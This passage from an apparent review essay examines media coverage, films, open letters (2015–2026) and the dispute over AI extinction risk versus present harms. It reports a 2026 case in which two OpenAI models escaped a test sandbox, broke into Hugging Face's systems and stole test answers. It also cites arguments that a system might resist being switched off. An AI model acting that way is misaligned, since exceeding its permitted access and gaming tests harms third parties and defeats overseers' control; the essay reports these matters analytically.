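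Fast and Horvitz treated the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. As a check, they trained a program to detect the fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. This shows that journalists and Reddit users became worried at about the same time, but not whether either group influenced the other.

Later researchers mostly agree that American coverage stayed favourable into 2020. Obozintsev examined three newspapers and a cable channel and found mainly positive stories. The two most common frames were "social progress", in which AI solves problems, and "Pandora's box", in which it runs out of control. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found social progress in 55 per cent of coverage from March to October 2020 and Pandora's box in 33 per cent. They counted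 both job losses and threats to human existence as Pandora's box, so their figures don't show which fear got more attention. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports a newer scheme with four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. This scheme separates extinction from nearer dangers but still has no separate category for job loss.

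Fast and Horvitz found that the general tone of New York Times coverage of AI remained optimistic while particular worries grew. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) overstates the change when it describes the newspaper as moving from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting. The same review describes a study which found that Chinese state-aligned media emphasised national pride and hardly mentioned risk.

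Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared countries more systematically. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to summarise the moral of each article in a sentence and a few keywords. North American articles tended to stress risk, greed, exploitation and bias, while those from elsewhere focused more on progress and cooperation.

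To check whether North American journalists were unusually worried about AI or negative about everything, Piper and Pearman examined another 4,000 articles that mentioned AI or had turned up in the search by accident, but were about something else. In North America, the models were likely to rate about 41 per cent of these as negative, against 33 per cent of the articles about AI. In the other regions, no more than 15 per cent of AI articles were likely to be negative. So North American news was more negative in general, and slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

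Piper and Pearman also found that the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 once they adjusted for how negative each article was. This second result is weaker evidence. A warning about AI usually makes an article negative, so the adjustment removes some of the concern they meant to isolate.

### The trouble with stock robots

Editors in a hurry choose from a small stock of pictures, and those who depend on advertising have a reason to prefer familiar, dramatic ones. They usually choose the Terminator or a white plastic man with European features. The Royal Society review objects that the white figure repeats an old racist association between whiteness and intelligence. Cave and colleagues add that showing robots with bodies may lead people to worry about machines with guns when they should be worrying about biased algorithms.

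These pictures also misrepresent both fears they illustrate. A superintelligent program could do its damage through computer networks, without a body. A picture of a robot at an office desk suggests that a machine takes over a whole job rather than some of its tasks.

### Do films make people afraid?

Films about AI reach many people. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 American survey in which 19 per cent had seen none of several well-known AI films. In another survey, 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though the question did not separate the three.

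People's fears also resemble film plots. *Great Expectations?* describes research in which people worried about robots acting on their own, replacing humans or escaping control, and notes that all three are typical of science fiction. But screenwriters may have chosen those plots because audiences already had the fears. Studies of individual viewers have had mixed results. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, which drew on a London film event, found that people who had seen more robot films liked robots more. The films may have made them like robots, or people who already like robots may go to see more films about them.

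Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same Americans more than once, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a single survey. Following technology news predicted a change in people's support for AI. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following that news. The repeated surveys show that these habits came before the change in support, but people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in ways the surveys did not measure.

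The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the complaint that campaigners frighten the public by calling autonomous weapons "killer robots". They surveyed 1,000 Americans, varying at random whether the questions used that name, and reported the results in Good Authority. The name made no difference to how many people opposed the weapons. They also asked half the sample about science fiction films before asking about weapons, to bring the films to mind, and again found no effect overall. People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so when the film questions came first.

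Carpenter concluded elsewhere that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever anyone calls them, though she thought the name did affect media coverage. The experiment is good evidence about the effects of a label and a brief reminder, but it cannot rule out a slower effect from decades of films, because nearly everyone in the sample had grown up with such films.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot and Frank*, a gentle story about an ageing jewel thief and his robot carer, or a film of similar length without robots. Those who saw the robot film reported a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference persisted two weeks later. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, a difference well within chance.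 With so few students, the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.65. Appel and colleagues stress an indirect route, in which a clearer idea makes people feel closer to robots and so more willing to use them. But they assigned only the film at random, so the links between a clearer idea, closeness and willingness are correlations. The study also used only a friendly robot film, so it cannot show how a frightening one would affect viewers.

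A 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, described by Brewer and colleagues, came close to testing how the Terminator pictures of 2012 affected readers. People read a short statement presenting AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box, and some also saw pictures of helpful robots or of film villains such as Skynet. Support for AI was highest when a hopeful statement came with a friendly robot and lowest when a warning came with a villain, though the differences were modest. A menacing picture can therefore strengthen a written warning slightly, at least for a few minutes. But the experiment measured support for AI. It did not test whether such pictures make people think that a disaster is more likely, or that a university is foolish to study it.

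*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that the effect of science fiction depends heavily on context. That is fair, but it also means nobody has shown that films created the public's fear of superintelligent machines. None of these experiments tested whether a film about unemployment makes people worry about their jobs.

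### Fiction as a way of thinking about risk

Some writers disagree with the critics and think these stories help the public judge new technology. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that stories of apocalypse may put people off useful technology, but argues that fiction also lets the public debate these possibilities, dismiss unfounded fears and give a fair hearing to fears that at first seem far-fetched. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws a similar lesson from the Terminator. A teacher could use the scene in which Skynet resists being switched off to introduce Omohundro's argument, then ask which parts of the film the argument does not depend on.

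Some participants in the Royal Society workshops believed that fear can also be useful, because frightening stories about nuclear power had encouraged engineers to take safety seriously from the start. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues suggest in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022) that stories can help researchers predict how people will react to new machines. They classified 115 fictional AI systems so that scientists could explain which ones their own work did or did not resemble.

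Fiction is less reliable as a source of solutions. Dihal points out in *From Homer to HAL* that a US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules meant to keep his fictional robots from harming people. She calls the laws "a storytelling device".

The study of *Robot and Frank* provides the best experimental support for the idea that fiction helps people think. But the students in it rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether what they had learned about robots was true.

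## Open letters and calls for a slowdown, 2015 to 2026

An open letter lets scientists word a warning themselves instead of leaving it to headline writers. Between January 2015 and July 2026, people worried about AI published five that drew wide attention. All five are mainly about keeping AI under human control. Jobs come up in three, but only in an attached research agenda, a rhetorical question and a preamble. Over this period the demands went from more research to a pause and then a ban, and the heads of the companies building AI also began to ask for limits.

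### A request for research, 2015

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, partly funded by Tallinn. An open letter followed within about a week. On 11 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories, including Hawking, the centre's three founders and the three founders of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind. The total later passed 11,000.

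The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was mild enough for almost anyone in the field to sign. The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and recommended research to ensure this. They mentioned neither extinction nor jobs. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, both signed it.

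Both fears appear in the attached research agenda, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), who thank Osborne and Hassabis of DeepMind for their comments. They begin with the economy, asking when and in what order machines will take over various jobs, and cite Frey and Osborne's paper. They also want research on how people could live well without work. Aristocrats once did and many citizens of Qatar do now, but unemployment often brings unhappiness and isolation.

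Russell and his co-authors put loss of control at the end of their agenda, under long-term priorities. They cite Omohundro and Bostrom on why a system might resist being switched off, and suggest designing systems that accept correction. They also quote a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but still wanted someone to study it. They compare spending money on an unlikely danger to buying home insurance, which people do without expecting a fire. The agenda runs from short-term to long-term problems, so its order doesn't show which fear they thought worse.

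Musk announced his gift to the institute on 15 January. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that it was for grants to fund the research the letter called for. Musk had attended the conference and signed the letter, so he probably didn't need persuading.

### A pause and a single sentence, 2023

Eight years later, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, and by early May the total was 27,565. Price, Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh signed, along with Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists. The signatories also included two researchers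 who had studied jobs, Osborne and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had modelled automation with Restrepo.

The institute put four questions to readers. The first asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda, and the second was "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. The order seems to run from a harm already under way to the worst one imaginable. A pause would have helped a little with both fears. It would have delayed any job losses from more powerful models, but employers could still have replaced staff with GPT-4. To deal with such losses, the institute asked governments, in the last item on a long list, to fund institutions that could cope with "dramatic economic and political disruptions".

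Some people complained that the letter advertised AI by exaggerating it, and others that a pause would let foreign rivals catch up. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute granted that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, but said the implications were profound if it was right. It also said six months was too short for rivals to catch up. That answer works only for a short pause, and the institute admitted in the same document that the safeguards it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It explained that some supposed signatories had never signed because the letter had leaked early and people had added false names.

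The companies did not pause. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the letter as a call that "Silicon Valley did not heed".

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which called in 22 words for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre said it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and it wanted experts to see how many others shared those worries.

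This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Of the 50 leading signatories on the centre's page, about 20 work at companies developing AI. None of the three was among the prominent names on the pause letter two months earlier, which called for a six-month halt to training. The new one-sentence statement warns that AI might kill everyone but proposes no action, so nobody can check whether the signatories kept to it.

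### A call for a ban, 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the institute's website later showed 134,015.

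Bengio signed again, as did Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. The institute had also sought signatories from well outside science and economics. Prince Harry signed, and so did Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, several evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI.

The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) lists concerns that start with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and end with extinction, though the statement itself doesn't mention jobs. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses the same order and puts "even" before extinction, so the list probably runs from the mildest harm to the gravest. Opening with people's livelihoods also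 suits a campaign that needs public support.

Russell told the institute that the proposed prohibition was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But it would end only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and they have disagreed about the danger since Hawking's first warnings. If that disagreement continues, the prohibition would be permanent. The companies continued their work, and nine months later their employees wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research.

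### The companies' own staff, July 2026

By the summer of 2026 those employees also had real events to worry about. On 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI and disclosed that its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of its internal code. In July OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment. The models had found a previously unknown security flaw, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

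This is the closest real case so far to Omohundro's chess robot, because the models did serious harm while pursuing a harmless goal. It is weaker evidence that such systems would permanently seize power over humanity, a claim Thorstad disputes. The models took test answers, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, on 28 July. In it, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

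The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August the number was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a rough count by company, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic supplied almost half the signatures. The letter is good evidence that many senior people were worried, but most of their colleagues did not sign.

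The signatories warn that AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, but they mention neither extinction nor jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began by praising the commute. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean hacking, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

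The employees turned to the government because no company wanted to slow down alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slower race. If only one slows down, it loses its customers and the race continues. If its rival slows down too, it can still gain by breaking its word. Each therefore keeps going, whatever it expects the other to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. A promise to slow down works only if somebody can check that both companies are keeping it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, noted that antitrust law might also hinder an agreement between competitors.

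The companies may also have had a commercial motive. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another, with few published rules. A company in that position might well prefer a formal system, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

### How the five statements treat jobs

| Statement | Signatories | Main demand | Jobs | Loss of control or extinction | Result |
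|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, January 2015 | 11,251, many of them AI researchers | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Absent from the letter, first in the agenda | Absent from the letter, last in the agenda | Musk paid for research grants |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | 27,565 by May 2023, including scientists and business leaders | Six-month pause in training models beyond GPT-4 | Second of four questions | Third and fourth questions | Companies did not pause |
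| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | AI scientists, other academics and company heads | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Absent | The whole subject | Company heads acknowledged the risk in public |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 134,015, including scientists, politicians, clergy and celebrities | Ban on superintelligence until safe and publicly supported | First concern in the preamble | Last concern in the preamble | Development continued |
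| AI company employees, July 2026 | 1,324 by early August | US support for tools to pace AI development | Absent | Loss of control is the main subject; extinction is absent | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Company leaders were involved from the start, but when DeepMind's founders signed in 2015, they were endorsing a request from outside scientists and a small institute. In its 2023 pause letter, the institute wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". By 2026 company leaders and their staff were making the requests themselves, and they knew things about their unreleased models that outsiders did not.

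The heads of leading AI companies signed the texts of January 2015, May 2023 and July 2026, none of which mentions jobs. They are not among the prominent signatories of the other two, which do mention jobs. This may be because companies that sell automation would rather not sign a warning against it. But those two texts also made the strongest demands, a pause and a ban, and that alone could have kept the executives away. Some of them, including Amodei, were also predicting large job losses in interviews and essays, so they were not avoiding the subject.

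The tools the employees wanted would also do little for workers. A slower pace would give people more time to retrain, but a company could obey every rule about self-improving AI and still sell a system that replaces half of an office's staff.

### The executives' calls, September to November 2026

Pressure on the companies grew in early September. A letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026) urged them to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with independent checks. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer". Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic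 boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. In a passage quoted in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted independent auditors and international cooperation, and promised that progress would "still seem fast". Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed on social media. Amodei had earlier dismissed any substantial slowdown as unworkable because authoritarian countries would keep going.

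In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He still opposed a general pause, but he wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

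The waiting period is the newest idea in the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that a company takes 60 days to build a model and then immediately sets it to work on its successor. That makes about six generations a year, and a 60-day wait after each one would reduce it to three. If AI sped up the work until building a model took only ten days, the company would get through 36 generations a year without the wait, but only about five with it. So the rule would have most effect in the runaway case that Good and Hawking described. It would not limit how much better each generation could be, and somebody would have to decide which models count as "much stronger".

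Anthropic itself adopted a shorter version, a 14-day wait, and put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If each generation took ten days to build, a 14-day wait would still allow about 15 generations a year.

### The case against the slowdown

The industry soon split over the idea, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported four days after Amodei's first essay. Some objectors questioned the proposers' motives. A machine that could end civilisation sounds worth buying, so an alarming letter might work as an advertisement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote in September, and its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of his November plan, Parekh notes. But the charge fits some signatories badly. Price and Russell were not selling AI models when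 they signed in 2015, and the 267 employees who signed anonymously in 2026 got no publicity for it. Even if Amodei did gain from the alarm, that would not show whether the danger was real.

The political scientist Dave Karpf made a better objection, one that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He pointed out, though, that Anthropic was winning the race and was telling investors about a possible market of 30 trillion dollars. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf concluded that the industry should not be trusted to police itself. (It is also hard to see how AI could earn anything like 30 trillion dollars without doing a great deal of work that people are now paid for, which brings back the fear that the employees' letter left out.)

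Amodei's November plan answers part of this, because it would give power to the government and to outside testers. Critics on the right had a different objection. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the plan, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The worry makes economic sense. If testing and inspections cost 50 million dollars a year, a company with 50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with 100 million would spend half. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies with the most advanced models, so the effect on smaller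 companies would depend largely on where Congress sets that threshold.

The same suspicion surrounds models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In late July a group of technology companies published a letter praising them, which Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that his company had "never advocated for a ban" on such models, Willison reports, but warned that people could misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Huang, who had signed the mild 2015 letter, disagreed with Amodei all year about both open models and China, according to Parekh's second article on the plan.

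China is the hardest problem for the signatories. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the danger remains and the United States loses its lead. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for this to matter, but that argument doesn't apply to a lasting slowdown. The employees therefore asked for an international effort, and some experts told Nolan that a deal could resemble nuclear arms control, with each side checking on the other. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. None of this shows that China would agree or that inspectors could detect secret training. The signatories' best reply is that they asked first for ways to verify a slowdown, which governments can develop before deciding whether to have one.

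Much also depended on Trump. When the executives made their call in September, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reported. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he set up a task force on the subject under his director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

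He had moved from denying the danger to admitting that it needed managing, but he still rejected the kind of law that Amodei proposed eleven days later. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so he will not control the legislators who first consider the plan, though he can still veto what they pass.

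## The dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

On 31 March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in AI training, four researchers who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarks on machine-made media, but called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. They wanted people to focus on *present harms*, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs.

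### What the critics think gets lost

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction argue that attention is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on runaway machines has less time for wrongful arrests caused by faulty face recognition. They also argue that talk of distant catastrophe suits AI companies, because it advertises their products and because rules for machines that don't exist yet cost nothing to obey. Such talk also shifts blame, in their view, since people who picture the machine as an agent with its own plans may forget the managers who decided to sell it. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

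Their list of neglected harms starts with those to workers. They wanted a say for gig workers struggling to pay their bills, artists whose work companies had taken, and people traumatised by filtering AI output. Bender made the case again with the sociologist Alex Hanna in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They complained that company heads who met President Biden in the summer of 2023 made "toothless" voluntary promises that hinted at an apocalypse. Meanwhile, employers were laying off people in stable jobs and rehiring them at lower pay to correct the machines' output. That October, in a letter published by TechEquity Collaborative (2023), workers and civil society groups asked the leader of the US Senate to protect workers' rights in any AI law.

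In this dispute, the people who raise fears about jobs are critics of the focus on superintelligence. They worry mostly that jobs will get worse, and much less about a world without work.

People still claim that fear works as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes an alarming story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published without mentioning the human prompts and interventions behind it. Writers repeated the story, which both impressed and frightened the public. But advertising through alarm is risky. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that when a company warns that its technology may become vastly more powerful, people naturally ask why it is racing to build it.

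In support of their argument, Bender and Hanna wrote that language models could not reason at all, but later models plainly can. Their point about who is to blame does not depend on how capable the models are, and Bender has not changed her priorities. She told National Geographic that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

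### The reply that people can worry about both

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price, the co-founder of the Cambridge centre, asked why they shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Some people on the critics' side made a similar point. Gebru signed another statement on AI harms that year along with former White House advisers. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, one of those advisers, Alondra Nelson, cited a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both needed urgent attention.

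The most careful reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. They divide the critics' argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, public debate about the future, and laws about the future. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

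They find little support for any of the four claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold to 25.2 billion dollars, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, usually by playing down dangers. The governor of California signed several bills on faked images and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also think the two worries can support each other, since someone who fears a disaster has an extra reason to want companies regulated now. This argument works for rules such as testing and audits, but less well for research funding. They admit that cleaning racist text out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their evidence is also incomplete, because the veto shows that one politician resisted the extinction argument but not how much time his legislature had spent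 on it.

### The Zurich experiments

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

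The researchers divided people at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

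Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened. As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

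The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks, which tests whether talk of extinction distracts from them. The last column shows how easily chance could explain each change, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

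| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
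| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. The only negative change is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more people and found a slight rise. Calculating from their figures, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely given the June result. This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people dismiss nearer dangers.

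People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Job losses, bias and misinformation were among the immediate harms that worried people most. A caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reads "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". This overstates the findings, because rating a harm as more likely is different from fearing it more, and the main results combine job losses with other immediate harms.

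The design also has limits that a larger sample would not fix. Participants saw five headlines once and answered immediately. By 2024 all of them, including the control group, had lived through a year of news about extinction warnings. Any slow distraction would therefore have affected every group equally, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The rating scales also let people rate both dangers highly, whereas a minister with one bill to draft or an editor with one front page has to choose between them.

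Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments since. The closest later test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human work barely changed, and the data were about seven times more probable if there had been no change than if there had been one. However, the questions were mostly about whether AI would match doctors and teachers, so they measured what readers expected more than what they feared. The study also compared these readers' answers only before and after reading, with no comparison group for them.

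The same researchers tested the critics' point about language. Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms (how models "think and make the decisions they do") or without them (the "mechanisms behind them"). The wording made little difference to readers' views, including on who was responsible when AI caused harm. A single reading does not seem to shift blame from companies to machines, though Gebru and her co-authors may still be right about the effect of years of such language.

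### Laws, grants and summits

The more serious version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, accepts the Zurich results as evidence against the idea that such talk distracts individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' time.

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to the extinction camp, looked for signs that talk of extinction was distracting from present harms. Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as larger dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risk were about subjects connected with existential risk. The organisers said that other bodies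 were already dealing with bias and job losses, which is reasonable if ministers give those bodies as much attention.

Funding for groups working on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, had given Gebru's institute 1 million dollars over three years in 2021. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave 1.1 million over two years, raising the yearly amount from about 330,000 to 550,000 dollars. Its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, roughly quadrupled. Google searches for most present harms and for the people who campaign on them held steady or rose. When the researcher tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from general interest in AI, it seemed to slightly reduce searches about copyright and slightly increase those about the Algorithmic Justice League.

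This evidence is weak, as the researcher said. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, the same groups might have received even more without the extinction warnings, and none of the evidence covers newsrooms. Still, the simplest prediction, that campaigners against present harms would lose money and attention, did not come true in the first year. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about AI hype, later said he had been wrong about distraction. He thought the two camps had often helped each other in policy fights, though they disliked working together.

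Britain's House of Lords called the extinction warnings exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that neither side of the dispute thinks enough about poorer countries, and mentions Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were under way before language models existed.

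### Which warnings make people act

By 2025 some people who feared extinction had concluded that they should talk about other subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and write as advocates who want to mobilise the public.

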